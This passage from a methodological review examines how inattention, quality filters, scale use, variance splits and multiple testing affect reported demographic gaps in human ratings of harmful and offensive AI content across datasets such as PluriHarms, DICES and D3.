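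PluriHarms raters saw each prompt only once, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared individual raters' scores on similar prompts. They classified three pairs as the same request in different words. In 16.7% of comparisons within these pairs, a rater's two scores were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to increase the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The average ratings of these two prompts were also 15 points apart, so this rater may not have been careless. Many raters may have seen a difference in meaning that the one researcher who classified the pairs did not.

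Ghafouri and colleagues also used another measure of consistency. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy and child harm, then divided the variance of each person's ratings within a theme by the variance expected in a random selection of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of the raters, those with lower ratios, gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half.

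This ratio doesn't measure attention alone, because the prompts on a given theme range from mild to severe. Suppose one rater scores five privacy prompts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, in line with their severity, and another scores all five 90. If their other ratings are equally spread out, the second rater will count as more consistent and have the higher average. Some of the 13-point difference may therefore come from how the ratio works.

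Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out the less consistent raters changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. But in their appendix, where they simulated panels of five raters, using only the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict for 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. Using only the *less* consistent half changed it for another 11 prompts. The total is 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the headline figure seems to combine the effects of two opposite filters. We should also expect some verdicts to change whichever raters are removed, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose borderline prompts, aiming for 64% of them to have an intended harm level between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

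Inattention can create a false gap between groups only if it is more common in one of them. Ghafouri and colleagues found little sign that some groups are less consistent than others. In a model of 97 PluriHarms raters, no demographic trait predicted the inconsistency ratio at the 5% level, and they report a similar pattern in PRISM. This counts against inattention as a general explanation of group gaps.

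But 97 raters are too few to rule out differences that would matter. The ratio's standard deviation across raters was about 0.09. The estimate for Black raters was 0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.11, so they could be up to 1.2 standard deviations less consistent than the comparison group. The estimate for women was 0.04, with an interval from roughly zero to 0.09, so they could be up to one standard deviation less consistent. If the ratio is normally distributed, the two halves of the sample differ by 1.6 standard deviations on average, so one standard deviation corresponds to about 8 points on the harm scale (13.2 / 1.6), which is more than many reported group gaps.

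The direction of the estimate, though, suggests that women were slightly less consistent than men. Less consistent raters gave lower harm ratings, yet women in PluriHarms gave higher ones than men. Inconsistency is therefore unlikely to explain that gap, and may even have made it look smaller.

PluriHarms also probably contains few careless raters, because Li and colleagues had already removed most of the obvious ones. They screened applicants for English literacy and dropped the 8 of 108 participants who failed any of three attention checks. The remaining raters scored clearly harmful prompts 92 on average and clearly benign ones 6.6. The result doesn't apply to unscreened samples, where bogus respondents can be concentrated in particular groups.

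### What quality filters remove

Quality filters can remove people with unusual views as well as careless raters. Homan and colleagues flagged DICES raters who were suspiciously fast or repetitive, took unusually long, or disagreed with other raters unusually often. They then checked the flagged raters' answers by hand and excluded those whose behaviour still seemed suspicious.

Removing raters who often disagree with the most common answer can remove careful raters from a minority group. Suppose 80 raters from a majority group and 20 from a minority group each judge 100 items. The groups hold the same view of 70 items and opposite views of the other 30, and everyone makes a slip on 10% of items. Majority raters will agree with the most common answer about 90% of the time. Minority raters, who are just as careful, will agree with it only 66% of the time (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1), and people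 answering at random will agree with it 50% of the time. A filter that drops everyone below 70% would remove almost nine in ten of the minority raters. A 58% cutoff would keep nearly all of them and still remove more than nine in ten of the people answering at random. But a researcher who doesn't know how far the groups differ can't know where to put the cutoff.

The most common answer may not be right. In DICES-350, the crowd's majority verdict differed from a safety expert's on 34% of conversations, and in most of those the expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe". A rater who always agreed with the expert would therefore often have disagreed with the crowd. Harvey and colleagues point out more generally that annotators can agree because they have all misunderstood the task in the same way.

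The published counts show who was removed from DICES-350:

| Group | Before quality checks | After | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 61 | 47 | 23% |
| Women | 62 | 57 | 8% |
| Black | 29 | 23 | 21% |
| White | 30 | 25 | 17% |
| Asian | 26 | 21 | 19% |
| Latine | 22 | 22 | 0% |
| Multiracial | 16 | 13 | 19% |

If removals had nothing to do with gender, a difference in removal rates as large as the one between men and women would arise only about 3% of the time. More men may have rushed through the task, in which case the filter removed a false part of the gender gap, or some of the 14 excluded men may have held unusual views. The counts can't distinguish these explanations, and Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere disagreement from error needs more work. Inspecting cases by hand makes a filter less likely to remove people only for their opinions, but the inspector still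 has to decide which patterns look suspicious. The published DICES files flag raters as unreliable instead of deleting them, so anyone can compute a gap with and without them.

The attention checks in PluriHarms avoid this problem because they don't use other people's opinions. Raters had to choose a score in a stated range, such as 40 to 60, so anyone who read the instruction could pass. These checks can still change a group's make-up if less fluent readers of English fail them more often.

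### Adjusting away a real difference

An analyst can add measures of attention or attitude to the regression instead of removing careless raters. Whether this helps depends on whether the measure lies on the causal path from group to rating. Adding the recruitment batch removes a false difference between groups. But if group membership affects people's experiences, and those experiences affect their ratings, holding the experiences constant removes part of the difference the study was meant to measure.

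Suppose that 60% of group A and 30% of group B believe that slurs do lasting harm. In both groups, people who believe this give a comment an average of 60 points, and the others give it 40. The group averages are 52 and 46, a gap of 6 points. If the regression controls for this belief, the gap is zero. Both results are correct, because the first compares the groups as a whole and the second compares members of the two groups who share the same belief.

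*Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that raters' judgments of toxic posts were associated with both their identities and their attitudes. If an analyst puts both in one regression and the coefficient for identity becomes small, attitudes may explain why the groups differ, and it would be a mistake to report that the groups don't differ.

PluriHarms may be an example of this. Li and colleagues found no significant association between sexual orientation and harm ratings, but their model also included experience of online toxicity, which non-straight raters reported more of. If being gay or bisexual exposes people to more abuse, and abuse makes them stricter, that effect would appear in the model's estimate for toxicity experience instead of its estimate for sexual orientation. A simple comparison of average ratings might still show a gap between straight and non-straight raters.

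Attention is harder to classify because reading time can be part of a real reaction. Someone who feels targeted by a message may read it more slowly. A person who has often heard a slur may instead recognise it at once, and adjusting for reading time would then mistakenly count familiarity as haste. Errors on obvious items are a safer measure of attention, since a rater's values should hardly affect them.

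### Using the scale differently

Attentive raters who agree about the content can still choose different numbers. In POPQUORN, Black raters rated comments 0.18 points more offensive than Asian raters did, and rated emails 0.19 points more polite. Both may be real differences in perception, but a habit of choosing higher numbers would also produce both, even though separate groups of people did the two tasks. Such a habit cancels when raters choose between two answers, as an earlier section showed.

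Some raters avoid the ends of the scale. Suppose group A scores a severe item 90 and a mild one 10, while group B keeps closer to the middle and gives 74 and 26. Group B would have the same averages if 40% of its members answered at random around 50 and the rest answered like group A. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by looking at individual answers. Raters who only avoid the extremes still put items in the right order, so their choices between pairs of items will match group A's, whereas raters who answer at random will put many pairs in the wrong order.

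Raters may also interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Repeating items won't reveal these differences, because each rater can apply the same meaning every time.

The condition that a question and its scale mean the same thing to every group is called measurement invariance. To test it, researchers usually ask several questions about the same thing. A common model for the answer of person $i$ in group $g$ to question $q$ is

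$$y_{iq} = \nu_{gq} + \lambda_{gq}\,\eta_i + e_{iq}$$

Here $\eta_i$ is how hateful the person finds a comment, $\lambda_{gq}$ is how strongly answers to the question rise with that perception, and $\nu_{gq}$ is the starting point on the scale. Group averages can be compared fairly only if $\lambda$ and $\nu$ are both the same in each group. If people in two groups find a comment equally hateful but one group's starting point for "insulting" is 0.3 higher, that group's scores on the question will be 0.3 higher.

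Such a test compares questions with each other, so it can detect that one group gives unusually high scores for "insulting" but not for "humiliating" or "disrespectful". If a group gives higher scores on every question, the test can't distinguish a habit of using high numbers from a stronger perception of hate.

*The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) tested invariance for several questions about hate speech, comparing older with younger raters and people with different personalities, and reports that the answers failed a strict version of the test. Strict invariance also requires the residual noise $e$ to have the same variance in each group, which isn't necessary for comparing averages. The failure therefore shows that the groups answered in different patterns, but doesn't by itself prove that a gap between their averages is false.

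### Separating strict raters from hateful comments

Item-response models, which come from educational testing, estimate the rater's strictness and the severity of the content together. *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) applied one to ratings of about 50,000 social media comments. Raters answered ten questions about each comment, on topics such as insult, violence and dehumanisation. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which later used the same data to study AI raters, reports that 11,143 people took part and that 70 of the comments had more than 200 annotations each. Comments with so many raters help to place everyone on a common scale.

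The model gives the log-odds that rater $i$ chooses rating $k$ instead of the next lower one for comment $j$ on question $q$:

$$\log\frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = \theta_j - \delta_q - \alpha_i - \tau_k$$

The term $\theta_j$ is the comment's hatefulness, and $\delta_q$ is higher for questions that only extreme comments score highly on, such as the one about genocide. The term $\alpha_i$ is the rater's reluctance to give high ratings, and $\tau_k$ allows some steps on the scale to be harder to take than others. If someone rates everything one step higher than other people do, the model assigns that person a low $\alpha_i$ instead of assigning the comments a higher $\theta_j$.

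To see whether raters respond more strongly to hate against their own group, Sachdeva and colleagues fitted the model separately to comments about Black people and comments about White people. For the 4,276 Black or White raters who had judged both kinds, they subtracted each rater's reluctance on comments about Black people from that rater's reluctance on comments about White people. A general habit of using high numbers lowers both figures equally, so the subtraction removes its effect.

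The median difference was 0.35 for Black raters and −0.03 for White raters (p = 0.00013). A typical Black rater's odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring ratings were therefore 1.42 times as large for a comment about Black people as for an equally hateful comment about White people. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing the higher rating to 59%. For a typical White rater, the chance would fall from 50% to 49%. The ranges for Black and White raters overlapped widely. When Sachdeva and colleagues tested raters individually, most showed no significant leaning either way, but each had rated, on average, at most about six such comments.

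One of their example comments is also evidence against a general habit of choosing high numbers. It was an abusive message aimed at a Black person. Black raters scored it higher than White raters did for disrespect, insult, humiliation and hate speech, but the two groups gave similar scores for violence. Raters who preferred high numbers should have scored it higher for violence too.

This is better evidence of a real group difference than a gap in average ratings, but the model has no term for how strongly a rater responds to differences in hatefulness. Raters who answer at random or avoid the ends of the scale will seem reluctant on very hateful comments and strict on mild ones. If comments about Black people were more hateful on average than those about White people, a difference in carelessness between the groups could still produce part of the result. The hatefulness scores also come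 from the raters themselves, so the model can compare the groups but can't show which one judges a comment correctly.

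## How much disagreement lies between groups rather than between individuals?

Wide overlap like that which Sachdeva and colleagues found between Black and White raters is common. Two groups can differ on average even though most of the disagreement is among people in the same group. Researchers measure how much of the disagreement lies between groups by splitting the variance of the ratings into parts.

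### Splitting the variance

If the terms of the rating equation are independent of each other, their variances add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \sigma_v^2 + \sigma_\gamma^2 + \sigma_u^2 + \sigma_w^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2$$

From left to right, these are the variances of the item effects, the group effects, the rater effects within groups, the group-by-item effects and the residual noise. The appendix by Saakyan and colleagues gives enough detail to work out most of them for D3, where raters grouped by cultural zone (countries with similar values) scored the offensiveness of online comments from 0 to 4.

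| Source of variation in D3 | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Topic of the comment | 0.21 | 11% |
| Individual comment | 0.22 | 11% |
| Cultural zone | 0.02 | 1% |
| Rater, within a cultural zone | 0.41 | 21% |
| Residual, including group-by-item effects | 1.11 | 56% |

The zone figure comes from comparing two models. The variance in strictness between raters was 0.43 in the model without zones and 0.41 in the model with them. The variance between people in the same zone was therefore almost twenty times the variance between zones.

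The shares of variance due to groups and to individual raters depend on the items as well as the people. In CREHate, a dataset in which about 1,000 people from five countries judged whether posts were hateful, items account for about 53% of the variance and raters for 7%. This calculation uses the log-odds scale, where the residual variance is fixed at about 3.3. If researchers mix harmless posts with vicious ones, the item variance grows and every other share shrinks, even if the raters are the same people. Comparing the variance between groups with the variance between raters is therefore more informative than comparing it with the total variance.

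### A stable opinion or a slip?

More than half of the variance in D3 is residual. In *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) lists ambiguous items, uncertain annotators and genuine disagreement among the reasons labels vary. The residual can contain all of them. A developer would want a model to learn from a rater's stable opinion of an item but not from a momentary slip.

If the same person rates the same item twice, we can estimate how much of the residual each accounts for. Suppose the residual consists of a stable opinion of the item, $s_{ij}$, and a slip on occasion $t$, $e_{ijt}$. The stable opinion cancels when we subtract one rating from the other:

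$$Y_{ij1} - Y_{ij2} = e_{ij1} - e_{ij2}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(Y_{ij1} - Y_{ij2}) = 2\sigma_e^2$$

If D3 raters had judged some comments twice and the differences between their two ratings had a variance of 1.2, slips would account for 0.6 of the residual variance of 1.11. The other 0.51, which is more than the variance in general strictness, would come from stable differences of opinion about particular comments. If the differences between the two ratings had a variance of 2.2, slips would account for almost all of the residual variance.

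*Consistency Is Key* (Abercrombie, Rieser and Hovy, 2023) proposes using intra-annotator agreement, which is how consistently a person answers the same question when asked again, to separate the sources of label variation. Raters may simply repeat an answer they remember if they are asked again too soon, or may have changed their minds if they are asked too late. Few datasets include repeated questions, so Ghafouri and colleagues used similar prompts in PluriHarms instead.

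Research on other kinds of judgment suggests that the residual contains both random error and real differences in taste. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, reanalysed an experiment in which people arranged faces on a screen by how similar their personalities seemed. When participants repeated the task on a later day, the distances in their two arrangements correlated at only 0.39 on average. In another dataset, 2,501 people rated the attractiveness of 102 faces. After Higashi subtracted each rater's average and each face's average, 47% of the variance remained. But when Higashi split the raters into two halves, the same main patterns appeared in both, which pure noise would not produce.

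The largest pattern in the ratings was whether a person preferred male or female faces. Higashi's model could predict this preference well from 40 of a person's ratings. But from the same information, it correctly predicted which of four groups, defined by sex and sexual orientation, the person belonged to only 33% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The result concerns faces rather than chatbot answers, but it shows that people can have strong, stable tastes that are only weakly related to their demographics.

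### What demographics explain in eight datasets

Saakyan and colleagues measured how much of the variance between raters disappears when a model includes demographics or cultural zones. The demographic variables were age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. All eight datasets contain ratings rather than choices between responses.

| Dataset | What raters judged | Raters | Reduction from demographics | Reduction from cultural zones |
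|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | Harm in generated images | 636 | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in generated images | 379 | 4.4% (not significant) | 18.4% |
| PRISM | Chatbot conversations | 1,303 | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| DICES-990 | Chatbot conversations | 119 | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 505 | 10.5% (not significant) | 1.7% (not significant) |
| D3 | Offensive comments | 4,309 | 0.8% | 5.2% |
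| CREHate | Hate speech | 1,039 | 5.6% | 0.4% (not significant) |
| Severity | Types of harmful content | 1,416 | 1.6% | 3.3% |

Demographics significantly improved the model's fit in six datasets, and so did cultural zones. Including non-significant results, the average reduction was 5.25% for demographics and 5.08% for zones. In the six datasets where demographics were significant, the average reduction was 4.5%.

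The largest reduction from demographics, 10.5%, was not significant, while the smallest, 0.8%, was highly significant. This can happen because added variables always explain some variance by chance. If an analyst sorts 100 raters into 11 groups at random, group differences will on average explain about 10% of the variance in the raters' scores. This share is smaller with more raters and fewer variables, and D3 has thousands of raters and only four demographic coefficients.

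Saakyan and colleagues don't describe a correction for this. For ratings on a scale, the usual fitting method corrects for it automatically, and they seem to have used that method. When they added zones to a model of DIVE that already included demographics, the rater variance rose by 0.27%, which would be very unusual without a correction. The usual method for yes-or-no ratings doesn't correct for it, so the figures for NLPositionality, CREHate and DICES-990 are probably too high.

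For two of these datasets, we can estimate how much of the reduction is due to chance. If demographics had no effect, the chi-square statistic for the improvement in fit would on average equal the number of added coefficients. For NLPositionality, the published results imply a statistic of about 22.5 with 14 coefficients, so chance alone would produce about 62% of the improvement, leaving about 4 percentage points of the 10.5% reduction. For CREHate, with a statistic of 33.6 and 9 coefficients, the 5.6% reduction falls to about 4.1%.

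The 18.4% reduction from cultural zones in CulturalFrames may partly reflect differences between images, because the nested design can make these look like differences between cultures. Without this dataset, the average reduction from zones is 3.2%.

### How large a gap is 5%?

Let $\Delta$ be the gap between two groups of equal size, and $\sigma_R$ the standard deviation of strictness among all raters. Each group's average is half the gap away from the overall average, so the variance between the groups is $(\Delta/2)^2$. If this is a share $s$ of the variance between raters, then

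$$s = \frac{\Delta^2}{4\sigma_R^2}, \qquad \Delta = 2\sigma_R\sqrt{s}$$

With $s$ at 5.25%, the gap is 0.46 standard deviations. The spread within each group is slightly smaller than the overall spread, at $\sigma_R\sqrt{1-s}$, so a random member of the stricter group is stricter than a random member of the other with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma_R\sqrt{2(1-s)}}\right) = \Phi(0.33) = 0.63$$

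where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table shows how often the stricter group would come out higher in three kinds of comparison. The column for single ratings uses the D3 variances and treats the scale as continuous.

| Share between groups | Gap in standard deviations | One rating of the same comment from each group | The usual strictness of one rater from each group | The average strictness of 50 raters from each group |
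|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | 53% | 56% | 84% |
| 5.25% | 0.46 | 57% | 63% | 99% |
| 10.5% | 0.65 | 60% | 69% | Over 99.9% |

With a between-group share of 5.25%, we could be almost certain which of two groups of 50 raters would be stricter on average, but if we compared just one rating from each group, we could predict the stricter one only slightly better than chance. With D3's variances, a company that hired only from the more lenient group would get harm scores averaging 0.15 points below those of a balanced panel, which could move borderline items below a safety threshold.

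A small share can also hide a large gap if one group is small. If a group makes up a proportion $p$ of the raters, the share becomes

$$s = \frac{p(1-p)\Delta^2}{\sigma_R^2}$$

A group that makes up 2% of raters and is on average one standard deviation stricter than everyone else accounts for only 2% of the variance between raters. But a random member of that group would be stricter than a random outsider 76% of the time.

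When there are several groups, some pairs can be much further apart than the between-group share suggests. In D3, raters in the African-Islamic zone averaged 0.49 points higher than those in the Confucian zone, or about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Gaps that run in opposite directions can also cancel in the overall average. Women's ratings in D3 averaged only 0.03 points higher than men's overall, but 0.26 higher in the English-speaking zone and 0.28 lower in the Confucian zone. D3 was the only one of the eight datasets where letting demographic effects vary by zone significantly improved the fit. It is also the largest and the only one that balanced age and gender within zones.

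### Items that only one culture considers unsafe

A reduction in rater variance shows only how much groups differ in general strictness, not how much they disagree about particular items. To look for such disagreements, Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four quadrants by two dimensions of values, traditional versus secular and survival versus self-expression. For each item, they estimated the probability that most people in a quadrant would call it unsafe, and counted the item as culturally sensitive if exactly one quadrant would probably do so. About 10% of items met this criterion in most of the datasets they tested. Raising the probability threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 reduced the share to about 3%.

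The method would flag some items even if the quadrants did not differ. If there are two quadrants and opinion about an item is evenly split in both, the chance of flagging it is about 31% with a reasonable number of raters. The chance is much smaller for items on which most people agree, but a safety dataset usually contains many borderline cases.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the pattern of flags in DICES-990. Its raters lived in the US and India, and 107 of the 130 flagged conversations were ones that only the quadrant containing India would call unsafe. Chance alone should produce about as many that only the other side would call unsafe. However, raters in India may have been stricter about everything, in which case the flagged conversations were borderline rather than culturally sensitive.

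### Why group averages say little about a person

The ecological fallacy is drawing a conclusion about an individual from their group's average. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested how well group membership predicts individual ratings of toxic comments. They gave their model a separate component for each group, such as each age band. It predicted no better than a model without groups or a model with people shuffled randomly between groups. But they tested one trait at a time, so combinations of traits might still have helped.

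Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested demographic attributes in combination. They trained a language model (Llama 3 8B) to predict 147,648 ratings by 2,614 people from five datasets on intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. One version of the model was given only the text. Others were also given either the rater's age, gender, race and education, or an arbitrary ID number, or both.

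When the texts were new but the model had been trained on other ratings by the same raters, demographics improved its predictions a little and rater ID numbers improved them much more. When the raters were new, demographics made almost no difference. Demographics helped considerably with raters who had a unique combination of traits, but not consistently with those who had a very common one. The model seems to have used rare combinations to identify individual raters and predict from how they had rated before.

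The variances in D3 show why information about a person helps prediction so much more than a group label. Once we know a comment's average rating, knowing the rater's cultural zone would reduce the typical prediction error by less than 1%, while knowing how strict that rater usually is would reduce it by about 15%. So Orlikowski and colleagues' result is compatible with real group differences of the size found in the eight datasets. The safety dataset also had only 104 people, and a model can't learn much about demographics from so few.

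In contrast, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) argue in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* that demographics do help if a model uses enough traits together. They report that their method raised the F1 score for predicting individual hate speech labels from 0.42 to 0.73. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the hateful posts with fewer false alarms.) But they split their data by text, not by rater. Of the 2,316 raters, 2,315 appear in the training data and 2,263 in the test data, so the model had already seen practically everyone it was tested on. With around seven traits per person, many profiles could again have been distinctive enough to identify individual raters.

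The model without demographics was also at a disadvantage, because it learned from majority labels but had to predict individual ones. The gain for hate speech almost disappeared when the researchers used other methods of representing the text. F1 rose from 0.698 to 0.708 with one and from 0.702 to 0.710 with another. On a second dataset, of toxic comments, gains of 0.03 to 0.04 remained. To show that demographics themselves help, the researchers would need to test the model on people whose labels were not in its training data.

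### Attitudes and experiences

Raters' attitudes and online experiences predict their individual ratings at least as well as demographics do. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, used a dataset in which each person rated the toxicity of 20 comments from 0 to 4. The raters also said which kinds of online content they used, whether they had seen or been a target of toxic content, and whether they considered it a problem. A model that predicted ratings from the text alone was off by 0.88 points on average. Adding either demographics or these survey answers reduced the error to 0.79, and adding both reduced it to 0.69.

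*Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (Jaggi, Murali and colleagues, 2024) used the same data with four other models. Survey answers gave a smaller error than demographics in all four, but never by more than 0.04 points. In one model, the error was 0.78 from the text alone, 0.76 with demographics and 0.73 with survey answers.

Here, too, a detailed profile can identify a person. Fleisig and colleagues found that fewer than 9% of the distinct sets of answers belonged to more than one rater, so their model might have predicted ratings by recognising individuals. Adding ID numbers made its predictions worse, which is evidence against this, but they suggest that the language model was bad at using numbers, so it may still have recognised people from a description in words. Survey answers also explain less than they seem to. Someone who says that toxic content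 is a serious problem will naturally rate toxic comments more severely, but this doesn't tell us why they hold that view.

### Asking a model to answer as a member of a group

Instead of recruiting raters, some researchers ask a language model to judge a text as, say, a Black woman would. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested this with 23 models on ratings of offensiveness, politeness and intimacy. They compared each model's probabilities for the five possible answers with the ratings of people from the group, first without giving the model a demographic profile and then with one.

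Models trained to follow instructions matched Black raters less well when asked to answer as a Black person, especially on offensiveness. Black raters scored comments about 0.21 points above the average on a five-point scale, but the Black profile raised the models' ratings by 0.32 points. Women scored comments almost exactly at the average, yet the "woman" profile raised the models' ratings by 0.16. The models' ratings thus exaggerated the differences between groups. With a profile, versions of the models without instruction training generally moved closer to the group's ratings, but partly because the profile corrected a general tendency to rate comments as too offensive.

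Each text had only about six ratings, so a group's ratings of a text often came from one or two people. This makes comparisons on a single text noisy, but that noise can't easily explain a consistent shift across thousands of texts.

### Measuring agreement within groups

Another approach is the Group Association Index, which Rastogi and colleagues used for the DIVE images. It is the ratio of agreement within a group to the group's agreement with outsiders, and it can detect groups that disagree about particular items even when their averages are equal.

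Its size is hard to interpret, however. Suppose we measure agreement by the correlation between two raters' scores and the groups have equal total variance. The index is then

$$\frac{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_w^2}{\sigma_v^2} = 1 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_v^2}$$

If the group-by-item variance is 0.4, the index is 1.4 when the item variance is 1 and 1.1 when it is 4. The same disagreement between groups therefore looks smaller in a dataset whose items vary more. A group's overall strictness doesn't affect a correlation, so in this version a group could score every item a point higher than other groups do and still have an index of 1.

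Carelessness also affects the index. Suppose two groups have the same opinions, but the total variance of ratings is 2 in the more careful group and 3 in the other because of extra noise. The index will be 1.22 for the careful group and 0.82 for the other. The high values for younger Black raters in DIVE, and the low ones for some of the oldest raters, could therefore reflect shared perspectives, differences in consistency, or both.

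Saakyan and colleagues add that measures of this kind rely on resampling, which needs many raters in each group. They prefer multilevel models, which can use all the data at once. But an analyst can use a model to detect disagreements about particular items only if it includes a term for them, and their models of the eight datasets don't have one.

### Why recruit by demographics anyway?

If most disagreement is between individuals, recruiters might do better to select people by their values or past ratings. Saakyan and colleagues reply that this is expensive and hard to do on a large scale, whereas age, gender and country are easy to ask about. A trait that explains only a small share of the variance in individual ratings can still be useful for recruitment, because changing how many raters have it can shift the panel's average. Saakyan and colleagues recommend recruiting by cultural background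 as well as by age, gender and ethnicity, but warn that people could use data on group differences to stereotype individuals.

Another argument doesn't depend on prediction. Fleisig and colleagues argue that when a statement may demean a group, the group's members should have a say in whether it is harmful, because they would be the ones harmed and are likely to know most about the harm. That would be a reason to recruit them even if their ratings were the same as everyone else's.

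A developer who recruits a varied panel by demographics can still learn each rater's preferences from that person's own answers, rather than treating the members of a group as interchangeable. Higashi could usually do this for faces and artworks from 10 to 20 judgments per person. With 20 ratings per person, the average correlation between predicted and actual ratings of other faces rose from 0.59 to 0.62, and the gain for artworks was about three times as large.

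## How many comparisons were run, and how large are the effects reported?

Most group gaps are small compared with the differences between individuals, so chance can easily produce gaps of a similar size. A researcher who tests one gap at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive if the groups don't really differ, but few studies test only one gap. If a researcher runs $m$ independent tests and none of the differences is real, then

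$$\text{expected false positives} = 0.05\,m, \qquad P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - 0.95^m$$

With 14 tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 51%. With 70 tests, it is 97%, and the researcher can expect three or four false positives.

The number of possible tests grows quickly, because researchers can compare every pair of groups on every question and every item. Five ethnic groups make ten pairs, so comparing each pair on each of the 350 conversations in DICES-350 would take 3,500 tests. If the groups did not differ, about 175 tests would still be significant at the 0.05 level by chance.

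Tests on the same raters are usually correlated, so false positives tend to occur together, although their expected number doesn't change. If a study happens to recruit some unusually strict women, women may look stricter on every question. Significant gaps on several questions therefore confirm each other less than they seem to.

### Correcting for many tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 70 tests, a p-value must be below 0.05/70, or about 0.0007. This keeps the chance of one or more false positives at 5% or less, but it makes real effects harder to detect. A study with an 80% chance of detecting a gap with a single test would have only a 28% chance at this threshold.

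The Holm method gives the same guarantee and is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/70, the next with 0.05/69, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. *Are we chasing ghosts?* recommends it for testing all the groups within one trait, such as every age band. A researcher who does this separately for five traits still has up to about a 23% chance of at least one false positive, if the tests are independent.

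The Benjamini-Hochberg method has a different aim, which is to keep the expected share of false positives among the significant results at 5%. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m} \times 0.05$$

That result and all those with smaller p-values count as significant.

Researchers disagree about whether exploratory studies need to correct for multiple comparisons. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024) makes no correction, on the grounds that individual tests are not what matters when there are so many. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) marks which results are significant before and after correction. Reporting both is more useful to readers, who can otherwise easily mistake a chance result in a long table for a real effect.

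Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, also report significance both before and after correcting for multiple comparisons. They calculated the Group Association Index, and the two measures of agreement it is based on, for 20 groups drawn from the 104 retained raters in DICES-350. Ten groups were defined by one trait and ten by ethnicity and gender together, which gives about 60 results. Seventeen were significant at the 5% level, but only two remained significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, one for a group of 12 Latine women and the other for a group of nine White men.

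Prabhakaran and colleagues note that they found many more significant results than chance would predict. At a 5% threshold, we would expect three false positives in 60 tests. But they define the p-value as the share of random shuffles that are more extreme than the observed result in the same direction, whichever direction that is. A nominal 5% test then produces false positives about 10% of the time, so the expected number is closer to six. The 17 significant results also overlap, since the index is calculated from the other two measures and Latine women are part of the Latine group.

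### Seventy coefficients from 1,095 people

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the US and Germany. Each person judged five AI responses on five dimensions: toxicity, stereotypical bias, helpfulness, sensitivity and emotional awareness (how well the response recognises the user's emotions). Raters said how far they agreed that a response had each quality, rather than choosing between responses. Only 138 of the raters were Black, and 94 were aged 51–60.

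For each dimension, Ali and colleagues fitted a model with 14 demographic coefficients. Each one compares a group with the reference group for that trait, such as men with women or conservatives with liberals. That makes 70 coefficients, of which we would expect about 3.5 to be significant at 5% if no groups differed. Seven were:

| Group and reference group | Dimension | Odds ratio | p-value | Survives Bonferroni | Survives Benjamini-Hochberg |
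|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black against White | Sensitivity | 1.58 | Below 0.001 | Yes | Yes |
| Men against women | Stereotypical bias | 0.79 | Below 0.001 | Yes | Yes |
| Aged 51–60 against 18–30 | Helpfulness | 0.59 | Below 0.001 | Yes | Yes |
| Black against White | Emotional awareness | 1.44 | 0.001 | No | Yes |
| Men against women | Toxicity | 0.82 | 0.002 | No | Yes |
| Conservative against liberal | Sensitivity | 1.28 | 0.006 | No | No |
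| Conservative against liberal | Emotional awareness | 1.27 | 0.01 | No | No |

Seven significant results out of 70 are weak evidence on their own, since we would see at least seven about 6% of the time if the tests were independent and no groups differed. The smallest p-values are stronger evidence. Three of them round to 0.000, and we would expect only 0.035 that small by chance.

Neither result for conservatives remains significant under either correction. A search through 70 coefficients could easily have turned up gaps like these by chance, though this doesn't show that conservatives and liberals agree. Significance also depends on which tests we group together. If we apply Benjamini-Hochberg separately to the 14 coefficients for each dimension, the difference in sensitivity ratings, which are higher among conservatives, remains significant.

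The study drew each rater's five responses at random from the same pool of about 1,760, so no group received worse responses except by chance. The model includes a random term for each rater to account for repeated ratings from the same person. Black raters' higher scores don't seem to come from a general habit of agreeing with statements, because their ratings for toxicity and bias were almost identical to White raters'.

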